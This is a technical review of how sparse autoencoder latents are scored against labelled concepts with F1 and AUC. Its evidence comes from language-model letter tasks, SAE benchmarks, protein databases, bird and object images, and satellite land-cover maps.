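Latent 6510 in the study detects tokens that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 fires on variants of "short" instead.

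Latent 1085 also carries information about the first letter. Its direction is about a fifth as similar to the probe's as latent 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so the two latents contribute similar amounts. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of its direction that matched the probe.

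*A is for Absorption* calls this "feature absorption" and shows why training encourages it. Let p be the direction for a general concept, such as "starts with S", and c the direction for a specific one that always implies it, such as "short". When both are present, the activation vector is p + c, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- The general latent adds p and the specific latent adds c, each with an activation of 1.
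- The general latent stays off, and the specific latent adds p + c with an activation of 1.

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second halves the total activation on inputs with both features, which lowers the sparsity penalty. In the paper's artificial example, the general feature is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so absorption reduces the average total activation of the two latents from 0.30 to 0.25. The general latent then fails to activate on a fifth of the inputs that contain its concept. Its precision is still 1, but its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89. Recall falls further with each additional word that a specific latent absorbs.

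Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature was allowed to vary, its latent reached 1.00 when the feature appeared alone but only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. A cutoff of zero would detect the general feature in both cases, but a cutoff of 0.3 would miss it in the second. Raising the cutoff to remove false positives can therefore reduce recall more than expected.

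Low recall can also occur when an SAE splits a concept across several latents. For the letter L, one SAE had separate latents for capital and lowercase letters. A probe that used both had an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe that used one. In the study, any gain above 0.03 counts as a sign of a split. Splitting is easier to handle than absorption because the two latents have clear meanings and together cover the concept.

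The same task shows how arbitrary an F1 threshold can be. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a first letter if its F1 exceeds 0.4. A latent could meet this threshold with a precision or recall of just over 0.25 if the other were 1. Latent 6510 passes easily, but its score doesn't show that "short" is among the tokens it misses.

### Benchmarks that choose one latent per concept

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes k-sparse probing on five text datasets, covering concepts such as a text's language or a person's profession. A later version called sae-probes uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. Chanin ran both versions five times on the same 65,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The scores are average accuracies.

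| | Original version | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 5 | 113 |
| Accuracy with one latent | 0.722 | 0.763 |
| Accuracy with five latents | 0.852 | 0.800 |
| Smallest reliable difference with one latent | 0.035 | 0.004 |

The last row gives the smallest gap between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise. With the original version, a gap of 0.02 between two SAEs could easily come from the random seed.

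Retraining the SAEs with different random seeds adds more variation. Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, training each from three seeds. On the original one-latent test, a different SAE scored best with each seed. The sae-probes version detected a small but real difference between the four. If a study trains each SAE only once, the one it reports as having the best single latents may therefore have scored highest by chance.

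Accuracy also does not determine F1. If half the texts in a dataset contain the concept, a latent with an accuracy of 0.722 could have an F1 anywhere from 0.61 (perfect precision, recall of 0.44) to 0.78 (perfect recall, precision of 0.64).

### AxBench and the choice of latent

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of four places across two Gemma 2 models. Each concept was the automatically written description of an SAE latent. Each had 144 labelled texts for training and about 72 for testing, half of them containing the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained it.

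For each concept, they scored the latent whose description had supplied the concept and the latent with the highest AUC on the training texts. The second choice is much closer to the matching procedure described here. The table gives average AUC on the test texts.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 |
| Latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Classifier using word counts | 0.914 |
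| Linear probe | 0.940 |

Using labels to choose the latent closes about 90% of the gap between the described latent and the probe. Much of the described latents' poor performance therefore comes from inaccurate descriptions, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Searching the dictionary can often find a better detector.

The score for word counts makes the 0.917 less impressive. If counting words works as well as the best latent, the test can't show that the latent represents more than the vocabulary of the texts.

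Some latents may also have done well during selection because they respond to GPT-4o mini's style. GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote those without it. Responding to style is less useful on the test set, which includes harder negatives that GPT-4o mini also wrote. These use a related word in a different sense.

Wu and colleagues also calculated F1 at the cutoff that maximised it, first on balanced data and then after adding 3,600 texts without the concept, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. The ranking of the methods changed little, and the described latents did poorly in both settings. Wu and colleagues describe pooling by the maximum over tokens in their methods section but by the mean in their results, so we can't tell from their scores which works better.

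### Errors in labels written by language models

When a language model writes the texts, the labels record what it was told to write, which may differ from what the texts contain. In AxBench, the model wrote the ordinary negatives without regard to the concept, so some may contain it by chance. If 1% of the 3,600 added texts did, 36 labels would be wrong, about as many as there are texts labeled positive, and the F1 of a latent that detected the concept perfectly would fall to about 0.67.

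Language models can also label existing text. Anthropic asked several versions of Claude to rate a concept's relevance to a short passage from 0 to 10. The ratings correlated strongly and seldom differed by more than two points, although Claude 3 Haiku tended to give more all-or-nothing ratings. Manual checks also supported the ratings. However, related models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

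Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) provide a more direct check in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had GPT-4.1 mini write texts similar to those that activate a given latent, and people then judged 62 of the generated texts that had failed to activate their latent. Without knowing which texts were generated, the judges rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of generated texts that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 unrelated. GPT-4.1 mini's errors can therefore explain few of the latents' misses.

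### How often latents miss text like their own examples

Templeton and colleagues left a proper measurement of recall to later work. Anthropic first attempted one by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 passages of 128 tokens for each of the four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to give enough data, which left brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions.

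The three highlighted latents did not fire on most passages rated 9 or 10, even though a single firing anywhere in a passage counted. For example, the brain-science latent did not fire on a passage about why nerve fibres don't grow through scar tissue. Anthropic found that other latents often fired where the highlighted ones did not, including one that tended to fire on text very close to the word "brain".

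Some latents elsewhere in the dictionary had better recall, including one that fired on every passage rated 9 or 10 for tourist attractions. But searching by recall alone can return a latent with a different meaning. The most responsive latent for brain science seemed to detect descriptions of experiments on people, and the one for transit infrastructure was hard to interpret.

Tian and colleagues measured a latent's sensitivity, which is the share of new texts that activate it when those texts resemble its known activating examples. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short examples for each latent, without a description of the latent, and had it write ten similar texts. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. They applied this method to an SAE with about a million latents.

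Most latents did well. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of each latent's sensitivity, but a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or lower only about 3% of the time.

This looks far better than Anthropic's result, but the two studies measured different things. Anthropic tested latents against concepts that people had named, such as "brain science", while Tian and colleagues tested them against texts like the latents' own examples. A latent that fires on every text about brain scans and on nothing else would have perfect sensitivity in the second test but low recall for brain science in the first. Anthropic's test is the relevant one for matching latents to labelled concepts, although it covers only three latents.

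The selection of latents also favoured high scores. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened. This removed 79% of the latents in SAEs of this size, including many that fire rarely or depend on long contexts.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.92–0.94, and those with about a million averaged 0.85–0.87. Sensitivity also fell with size among smaller SAEs of seven types, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to prevent problems with larger dictionaries. At a given size, sensitivity was higher when L0 was higher. Absorption may be part of the cause, because in the first-letter task it was more common in SAEs that were wider or had a lower L0.

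## Evidence from protein databases

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. Protein databases label individual amino acids, while most text datasets label whole passages, so researchers can score a latent at every position in a protein without pooling. Simon and Zou studied ESM-2, which learned by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Its training used no annotations, so it could not have memorised the labels.

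### Expert labels for single amino acids

Swiss-Prot is the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. Its entries mark active sites, the amino acids that take part directly in a protein's chemical reaction, and motifs, short patterns with a known role. They also mark domains, larger units of structure or function that can be hundreds of amino acids long.

Biologists made the labels in protein databases for their own purposes, so a latent can't match them by picking up the style of a language model, as it might in AxBench. But many of the labels cover far more amino acids than a latent responds to, and some are missing.

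### How InterPLM matches latents to Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou's procedure, outlined earlier, has four steps in detail:

1. Train 20 SAEs on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. Each SAE turns a layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 latents.
2. Split 50,000 labelled proteins equally into a validation set and a test set, and keep the concepts that occur in more than 10 domains (here, any single annotated stretch) or on more than 1,500 amino acids in the validation set. This leaves 433 concepts.
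3. Score every latent against every concept at cutoffs of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 of the latent's maximum, and keep the best cutoff for each pair.
4. Count the pairs with an F1 above 0.5 on both sets.

For each layer, they kept the SAE with the highest average best F1 on a fifth of the validation set. This choice used labels, so it favours high validation scores, but it didn't use the test set.

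The table compares the latents with ESM-2's neurons and with SAEs trained on a copy of the model whose weights Simon and Zou shuffled.

| | Latents | Neurons | Latents, shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most matches in any layer | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Distinct concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

The shuffled model is a good control for chance matches because each of its SAEs has as many latents and cutoffs to search. Simon and Zou tried only six SAEs per layer on it instead of 20, but the smaller number is unlikely to explain a drop to zero.

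The result depends on the list of concepts. The SAEs trained on the shuffled model had hundreds of latents that each matched a single kind of amino acid. An SAE can recover the input token even from a model with meaningless weights, so a list that included amino acids would have made the shuffled model look interpretable.

The comparison with neurons is less fair. A layer has 32 times as many latents as neurons, and 25% of the latents matched a concept, compared with 14% of the neurons. Simon and Zou also rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1 and counted only high values as "on", so a neuron that marks a concept with low values could not match it. The latents matched 143 distinct concepts and the neurons matched 15. This difference is more convincing, although having more latents gives each concept more chances of a match.

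### What the 2,548 and the 143 count

The figure of 2,548 may count latent-concept pairs rather than latents. Simon and Zou call it a number of latents in their results, but in their methods they describe counting pairs, so a latent that matches two concepts would count twice. Pairs would fit better with their remark that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of latents.

The 143 concepts are the total across all six layers, so no single SAE is known to cover that many. They make up a third of the 433 concepts tested, and 97 of them are domains. None comes from the binding-site, helix or strand categories, although Simon and Zou tested all three. For helices and strands, missing labels are a likely cause, because Swiss-Prot marks them only in proteins with experimentally determined structures.

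These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The study appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2025, and Simon and Zou's released code now includes SAEs for a larger ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives 2,309 features for ESM-2 instead of 2,548, so the count may have changed between versions.

### Precision by amino acid, recall by domain

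Simon and Zou calculate precision in the usual way, but they count recall in domains:

recall by domain = domains in which the latent fires at least once / all domains with the label

Recall by domain, the share of domains in which a latent fires, was introduced for latents such as number 7653. This latent fires on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region found in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It has a precision of 1 and fires in all 45 of these domains in the test set, so its recall by domain and the resulting F1 are both 1. Ordinary recall, which counts positions, is only 0.011 because the domains are long, and it gives an F1 of 0.02.

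The latent identifies every tyrosine recombinase without error, so the ordinary score would be misleading here. Its recall is low because the label covers a whole domain, as biologists had no reason to mark those two positions separately. Few latents fire on long stretches of a protein, so with ordinary recall, a low firing rate would limit the F1 of most latents.

The adjusted score isn't an ordinary F1, because its precision and recall count different things. It doesn't correspond to an IoU, and it can rank two latents in the opposite order from ordinary F1. For example, suppose a concept's domains are 200 amino acids long. One latent fires on a single position in each domain, and another fires on each whole domain plus 40 amino acids at either end.

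| Latent | Precision | Ordinary recall | Ordinary F1 | Recall by domain | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position per domain | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole domain and its edges | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The adjusted score ranks the first latent higher, although only the second shows where the domain lies. This ranking is right for identifying which proteins contain the domain, but wrong for marking where the domain starts and ends.

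Firing on more positions in a domain also raises precision without changing recall. If a latent fires on one amino acid in each of 100 domains and on 100 amino acids elsewhere, its precision is 0.50 and its adjusted F1 is 0.67. If it fires on ten amino acids in each of the same domains and makes the same 100 errors, its precision is 0.91 and its adjusted F1 is 0.95.

A latent can easily fire in a long domain by chance. One that fires at random on 1% of amino acids will fire at least once in 87% of domains that are 200 amino acids long. If the concept covers only 1% of all amino acids, the latent's precision is 0.01, so its F1 is still too low to count as a match. But if the concept covers 40%, precision is 0.40 and the adjusted F1, which counts recall by domain, is 0.55, compared with an ordinary F1 of 0.02. Counting recall by domain is therefore safe for rare concepts, because low precision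 rules out random latents, but not for concepts that cover a large share of amino acids.

The definition of adjusted recall also helps explain why so many latents match so few concepts. Each conserved position in a domain can have its own latent with a perfect score. Simon and Zou found a group of latents that respond to different parts of the binding site in protein kinases, a large family of enzymes. The layer with the most matches averages at least 18 per concept. Publishing ordinary recall alongside adjusted recall would show how much of a domain each latent covers.

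### Ten domains are ten positives

When recall is measured per domain, each domain counts as one positive, whatever its length. A concept can qualify for Simon and Zou's list with 11 domains, or with only six if each is 300 amino acids long, because their total length then exceeds 1,500 amino acids.

Suppose a latent has perfect precision but a true recall of 0.2, which gives a true F1 of 0.33. With 11 domains, it has to fire in at least four to pass, and the chance of that is 16%. If the test set also has 11 domains, the chance of passing both times is about 3%. The second test helps a lot, but with 10,240 latents to search, some weak ones could still pass both. The walkthrough for Simon and Zou's released code sets the minimum number of domains at 25.

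The test set gives less protection against latents that respond to one family of similar proteins. Simon and Zou divided the proteins at random, and databases contain many close relatives of the same protein, so such a latent can pass on both halves. In the benchmarks for predicting protein function used in *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026), a large share of the test proteins had a close relative in the training data.

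This is harmless when the concept is itself a protein family, such as urease, a kind of enzyme. It matters more for a general concept such as "active site", because a latent might activate on active sites in only one family. Keeping all of a protein's relatives on the same side of the split would reveal this if the family made up much of the concept's data.

### What an F1 of 0.5 lets through

Three latents from the same study match the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to take in nutrients. Their F1 scores are 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, so the required score determines how many of them receive that label.

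Only the first latent is specific to these receptors. The other two also fire on barrels in other proteins, so "beta barrel" would describe them better. If their recall is perfect, their precision is 0.66 and 0.44 respectively, so more than half of the third latent's detections fall outside the label. All three latents get the same name if the required F1 is 0.5, but raising it to 0.8 would leave only the first with that name.

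Both the list of concepts and the threshold contribute to this problem. The list has no label for beta barrels in general, so a latent that responds to them broadly can match only the narrower label. Simon and Zou's threshold works well for showing that a dictionary contains biological information, but it is too low for naming individual latents.

### When a false positive is a missing label

Simon and Zou looked for missing labels among the apparent false positives of latents that already matched a concept well.

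Latent 939 fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a group of enzymes. Among the proteins that activated it strongly, only one lacked a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. InterPro, a separate database of protein families and domains, does list a Nudix motif for that protein.

Latent 436 fires on a stretch of about 80 amino acids in peptidase S1 domains, which are found in enzymes that cut other proteins. It also fires on a protein that isn't labeled as having this domain, but the InterPro database confirms that it does.

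In both cases, InterPro shows that the protein contains the motif or domain somewhere, and the evidence for its exact location is that the surrounding structure resembles the labelled examples. Simon and Zou chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't be used to estimate what share of false positives are really missing labels. Adding the missing label would hardly change the score for latent 939, because every other strongly activating protein already had the label.

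Missing labels matter much more for latent 9046, which fires in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of the proteins that activate it have a written description of this function but no marked binding sites. Simon and Zou used one fully labelled protein to suggest where the sites lie in the others, though they note that this needs further checking. If 80% of a concept's labels are missing at random, even a perfect latent has a measured F1 of 0.33.

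The same latent shows another way to miss a match. In the labelled protein, it fires on amino acids next to the binding sites, not on the sites themselves. The usual count treats each of these detections as a false positive, although the latent could lead a biologist to the sites. A latent that fires one position away from its target is not penalised if the label covers a whole domain, but it misses completely if the label covers one amino acid. This may be one reason why most of the 143 matched concepts are domains and none are binding sites.

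Few short motifs are labelled because they are slow to find. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* explains that researchers have to locate protein regions that share a function and then align them. By 2025, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, which specialises in short motifs, contained only about 350 of them.

In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) made the search for missing labels systematic. They matched latents to more than 20 sources of annotation and compared the three-dimensional structures of the regions where each latent fires. If an unlabelled region has the same shape as the labelled ones, the label is probably missing. This way, they found at least 491 missing labels for CATH, a database that classifies proteins by shape.

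Researchers can also use protein structure to test latents when there are no labels. Silberg and colleagues ran their latents on proteins known only from DNA collected in the environment. Of the 10,240 latents, only 615 (6%) fired on regions with consistently similar structures, but a latent can be meaningful without marking one particular shape.

Sometimes the database lacks a concept entirely. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 latents and then predict from the descriptions how strongly new proteins would activate them. The median correlation with the true activations was 0.72. The correlation between how well a latent could be described and how well it matched a Swiss-Prot concept was only 0.11. One latent responded to a spiral structure that Swiss-Prot doesn't label. A low best F1 is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless.

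### The same threshold on a larger model

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) kept the recall by domain and the required F1 of 0.5. They compared the 8-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2 on 476 concepts, using SAEs with 20,480 latents for both. The table shows the share of concepts with a match in their TopK SAEs.

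| Type of concept | Number of concepts | 3-billion model | 8-million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 76% | 28% |
| Regions | 55 | 36% | 24% |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 33% | 13% |
| Motifs | 37 | 14% | 8% |
| All types | 476 | 49% | 20% |

The larger model did better on every type in the table. Both SAEs had the same number of latents, so a larger pool of candidates can't explain the difference. Both also had 100 latents active at a time, but this is a looser limit for the small model, which has 320 dimensions per layer instead of 2,560. So some of the difference could come from this limit suiting the larger model better.

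Few motifs had a match, even in the larger model. Like binding sites, motifs have labels that cover few positions, so a latent that fires slightly to one side can easily miss them, whereas any position inside a domain counts as correct. The gap between domains and motifs may therefore reflect the scoring as much as the model.

For the small model, Parsan and colleagues found 95 matched concepts with a TopK SAE and 72 with a Matryoshka SAE. Simon and Zou's count of 143 matched concepts for the same model is not directly comparable because it combines six layers and they chose each layer's SAE for its F1 scores.

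In the small model, the TopK SAE had almost three times as many matching pairs as the Matryoshka SAE (844 versus 287), but it matched only a third more concepts. In the larger model, each type of SAE matched 233 concepts.

### Requiring more than an untrained dictionary

Other studies have dropped the fixed threshold. Lu and colleagues trained RumiFold, a general chat model, to predict protein structures and answer questions about them. They scored its SAE latents against 562 concepts for single amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins. They labeled a latent with a concept only if it detected that concept in held-out proteins more accurately than an untrained dictionary of the same size could.

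| SAE trained on | Latents with a label | Domains and motifs matched (of 179) | Binding sites matched (of 141) | Active sites matched (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The protein encoder that supplies RumiFold's input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before training on protein functions | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold after training on protein functions | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

Under the same rule, 1.1% of the untrained dictionary's latents received a label. If chance produces labels at a similar rate in the trained SAEs, it accounts for about one in twelve of RumiFold's labelled latents.

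The encoder's SAE has the most labelled latents but matches the fewest concepts, because most of its labelled latents detect protein families. Learning to fold proteins seems to have made the representation more interpretable according to every column except the first, which points the opposite way.

Many of the latents that detect particular kinds of amino acid would also pass an F1 threshold of 0.5. A latent for histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule that carries electrons, has an F1 of 0.96. Latents for cysteines in disulfide bonds and for signal peptides have F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.68.

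Lu and colleagues call their scores lower bounds because a missing Swiss-Prot label counts as a negative. Their claim holds if labels are missing at random, but not if biologists have mostly labelled the obvious cases and a latent detects only those.

### Balanced proteins and trained concepts

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, compared the F1 scores of the ten best latents in several kinds of SAE, but set no required score. They used 15 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, and collected 5,000 proteins for each term and 5,000 unrelated ones.

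With balanced classes, a latent that is always on has an F1 of 0.67, so Simon and Zou's threshold would have been too low to be useful here. The labels apply to whole proteins, so these scores aren't comparable with scores for single amino acids.

ProtSAE's latents scored higher than those of ordinary SAEs, but Liu and colleagues had used annotations to train some of ProtSAE's latents to represent particular concepts. A high score for one of these latents shows that the training worked. It is not evidence that the protein model had a separate direction for the concept, which a match in an ordinary SAE is meant to suggest.

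ProtSAE's extra training improves predictions of protein function made from all the latents together. Taking the best F-measure over all cutoffs, ordinary SAEs scored between 0.42 and 0.44, a linear probe on the underlying model's full activations scored 0.54, and ProtSAE scored 0.58.

### A strong association with a low F1

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used a much lower threshold for the structure-prediction model Boltz-1. A latent passed if its F1 for any of 15 concepts was more than 0.05 above its F1 with shuffled labels. They counted a latent as on when its activation reached 0.6 of its maximum. For a separate test with a language model as judge, they also discarded latents with an activation density above 0.85 and those that fired in fewer than ten proteins.

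The best latent for each concept, picked separately in each of 21 layers, had an average F1 of 0.84 for kinds of amino acid, 0.67 for structural classes such as helices, and 0.21 for Swiss-Prot's functional annotations. Requiring an F1 of at least 0.5 would therefore have excluded most of the functional matches, which are usually the ones biologists care about.

A low threshold admits more of these latents, but it makes it harder to rule out that a latent represents an amino acid rather than the labeled concept. Zinc usually binds to histidine or cysteine, so a latent that fires on every histidine will overlap with the zinc labels without representing zinc. To account for this, Jedryszek and Crook compared only amino acids of the same kind, measuring how much more common the zinc label was on the histidines and cysteines where a latent fired than on histidines and cysteines in general.

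For four latents, the zinc-binding label was 6 to 13 times as common where the latent was active as among all histidines and cysteines. This is good evidence that the latents are linked to zinc, but their F1 could still be poor. If 2% of all histidines and cysteines bind zinc, a latent with a 13-fold increase has a precision of 0.26, and its F1 can't exceed 0.41 even with perfect recall.

Another latent fires on the histidine in a three-amino-acid motif found in protein kinases. In proteins with the motif, it fired on no other amino acid, but it detected only 9 of the 23 copies in the dataset. Its recall is therefore 0.39 and its F1 is at most 0.56, which would barely pass Simon and Zou's threshold.

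## Evidence from annotated images and maps

Two recent studies use image and map labels to test whether single latents match known concepts, but they score the matches differently. Klotz and colleagues average the best F1 scores for a list of visual concepts and find that single latents fall well short of linear probes. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, count the map classes for which at least one unit reaches a low AUC threshold. They find that the model's original activations cover almost all of the classes, more than any SAE does.

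### Bird attributes and everyday objects

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on the image models CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Both models turn each image into a single vector, so no pooling is needed. The labels come from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 object classes.

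The SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 latents. All types except JumpReLU had 32 active latents per image, the average number of attributes in a CUB photograph. As described earlier, the score is the average best F1 over all concepts, with a cutoff of zero and no minimum score.

On CUB, every type of SAE scored well below linear probes, even when up to three latents could be combined. CLIP's vectors therefore contain information about the attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in one or a few latents. Scores were higher on COCO, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to its shorter list of broader, more distinct concepts.

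### Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE

On both datasets and with both image models, Klotz and colleagues found the pattern mentioned earlier, that larger dictionaries score better even when untrained. They therefore report an adjusted score:

adjusted score = average best F1 − average best F1 of an untrained SAE

Subtracting the score of each SAE's untrained counterpart can change which SAE ranks first. Suppose an SAE with 256 latents scores 0.30 and one with 4,096 scores 0.34, while their untrained counterparts score 0.08 and 0.16. After the subtraction, the smaller SAE leads by 0.22 to 0.18.

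The adjustment also lowers the highest possible score. In this example, a perfect SAE would get 0.92 at the smaller size and 0.84 at the larger. Dividing each adjusted score by its maximum would put the sizes on the same scale, and the smaller SAE would still score higher, at 0.24 versus 0.21.

When Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one, the average best F1 dropped clearly on both datasets. Two other measures of interpretability did not separate trained from untrained SAEs in this way. The first, how much a latent's activating images resemble each other, barely changed. The second, how well an SAE keeps similar images close together, was higher for the untrained SAE.

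After the subtraction, larger dictionaries sometimes scored lower. On CUB with CLIP, scores peaked at 256 latents for Matryoshka SAEs and at 512 for BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents per image across a batch rather than the number for each image. This may be partly because the firing rate limits F1. The average CUB attribute is present in about 10% of images. With 32 active latents, the average firing rate is 12.5% in a dictionary of 256, which caps F1 for such an attribute at 0.90, but only 0.8% in a dictionary of 4,096, which caps it at 0.14.

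This can't be the whole explanation, because TopK SAEs with the same average firing rates peaked at 2,048 latents. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed new CUB images less accurately as they grew, which suggests they overfitted the training images.

### Ignoring activation strength on purpose

Klotz and colleagues chose a scoring rule that penalises latents whose activations fall in separate ranges for different concepts. They think such a latent has not separated the concepts well enough.

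Suppose a latent activates strongly on all 50 images of horses, weakly on all 50 images of dogs, and on nothing else. At a cutoff of zero, its F1 is 0.67 for each concept. A cutoff between the weak and strong activations would raise its F1 for "horse" to 1. The lower score is appropriate if each latent is supposed to stand for one concept, but someone who just wants a horse detector would use the higher one.

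This argument justifies ignoring activation strength, but it gives weaker support for a cutoff of zero. A horse latent that also had faint, meaningless activations on 50 other images would get the same 0.67, although it doesn't represent a second concept.

Klotz and colleagues also tried a matching method that uses activation strength. On COCO it was competitive in small and medium dictionaries, but on CUB its adjusted scores were close to zero, and its one-latent version did worse than an untrained SAE. But the comparison favours the on/off method, because the final score is an F1 computed from on/off values.

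### Why F0.5 suits latents that work together

A concept such as "striped belly" may have no latent of its own. Klotz and colleagues therefore also build small groups of latents:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the images with the concept.
2. Remove the images that it detects from the target.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the images still in the target.
4. Count the concept as present if any chosen latent is on, and stop when another latent no longer improves F1.

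They recommend choosing each latent by F0.5, which favours precision. A later latent can detect images that an earlier one missed, but it can't remove the earlier one's false positives.

| Latent | Images with the concept | Images without it | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 45 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Selection by F1 starts with latent A, whose 60 false positives limit the group's F1 to 0.77 even if later latents find every image A missed. Selection by F0.5 starts with latent B and adds C, and the two together reach an F1 of 0.95. This reasoning doesn't apply to a latent that has to detect the concept alone, because no other latent will make up for its low recall.

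When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per attribute in one SAE, half of the CUB attributes used five or fewer. They consider the few attributes that needed more than ten to be poorly learned.

One-latent scores, raw and adjusted, appear only as curves, but figures for groups of ten latents give a rough range for the adjusted scores. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, taking the ten latents with the highest individual F1 gave adjusted scores of 0.08 with 256 latents and 0.16 with 2,048. Building the group step by step gave 0.34 and 0.40. For each SAE size, the one-latent score must lie between the two methods' scores, because adding latents steadily lowered the score of the first method and never noticeably lowered that of the stepwise one.

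A higher matching score did not always mean that latents responded as expected when the researchers edited one attribute or object in an image. Larger TopK SAEs matched CUB attributes better but responded less reliably to such edits. On COCO, SAEs with higher one-latent scores tended to respond worse.

### How many latents should be active

Klotz and colleagues also varied the number of active latents, k, in TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents trained on CLIP's vectors. On CUB, adjusted scores peaked when k was 16 or 32 and fell sharply at higher values. On COCO, they were stable up to 32 and then fell.

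The table applies the earlier formulas to an attribute present in 10% of images. The last column is the expected F1 of one latent that fires at random.

| Active latents | Average firing rate | Highest possible F1 | F1 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 6.3% | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The ceiling keeps rising, so it can't explain the fall after 32. More likely, the extra activations mostly occur on images without the concept, which would lower precision as it did on synthetic data and in the first-letter task. Subtracting the untrained SAE's score may also cause part of the fall. If the untrained SAE has the same number of active latents, its score rises with k too, and by more than the last column shows, because that score is the best of 1,024 candidates. Plotting the raw score beside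 the adjusted one would show how much of the fall comes from the trained SAE.

### When the labels are too narrow or wrong

Klotz and colleagues name as their main limitation that matching depends on how complete and fine-grained the annotations are. They looked at the four images that most strongly activated the latents matched to various concepts, and found several kinds of mismatch:

- For "orange upperparts", three of the four birds were orange underneath instead. The latents seemed to represent the colour but not where it was.
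- For "striped breast", the birds looked striped, but some of the labels disagreed.
- For "sports ball", all four images were about tennis, but one of them neither showed a ball nor had the label.
- For "purple underparts", none of the four birds had the attribute, which is very rare in the dataset.

Only the striped-breast example is clearly due to label noise. In the orange-bird example, the label is narrower than the latent. If a latent fires on all 100 orange birds in a dataset and only 25 have orange upperparts, its precision for "orange upperparts" is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40, even if every label is correct. Adding "orange" to the list of labels would give the latent a perfect match.

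This problem recurs across many CUB attributes because the dataset labels the same colours separately for different parts of the bird. Klotz and colleagues suggest that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share one latent for yellow. That latent could have a low F1 for all three attributes, and each low score would reduce the average.

### Land cover in satellite embeddings

Benson and colleagues studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite images as an embedding of 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. Their SAEs turned each embedding into 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per square.

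The labels come from 14 published maps of land cover, land use, soils and similar categories. For each class, the AUC of every unit's activation is calculated on up to 2,500 squares with the class and as many without it. An AUC below 0.5 is replaced by 1 minus its value, so a unit whose activation is low where the class is present also counts. Coverage is the number of classes, out of 159, for which at least one unit reaches the required AUC.

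| Representation | Units | Classes at 0.60 | Classes at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | 64 | 151 | 147 |
| Principal components | 64 | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 1,024 | 146 | 126 |
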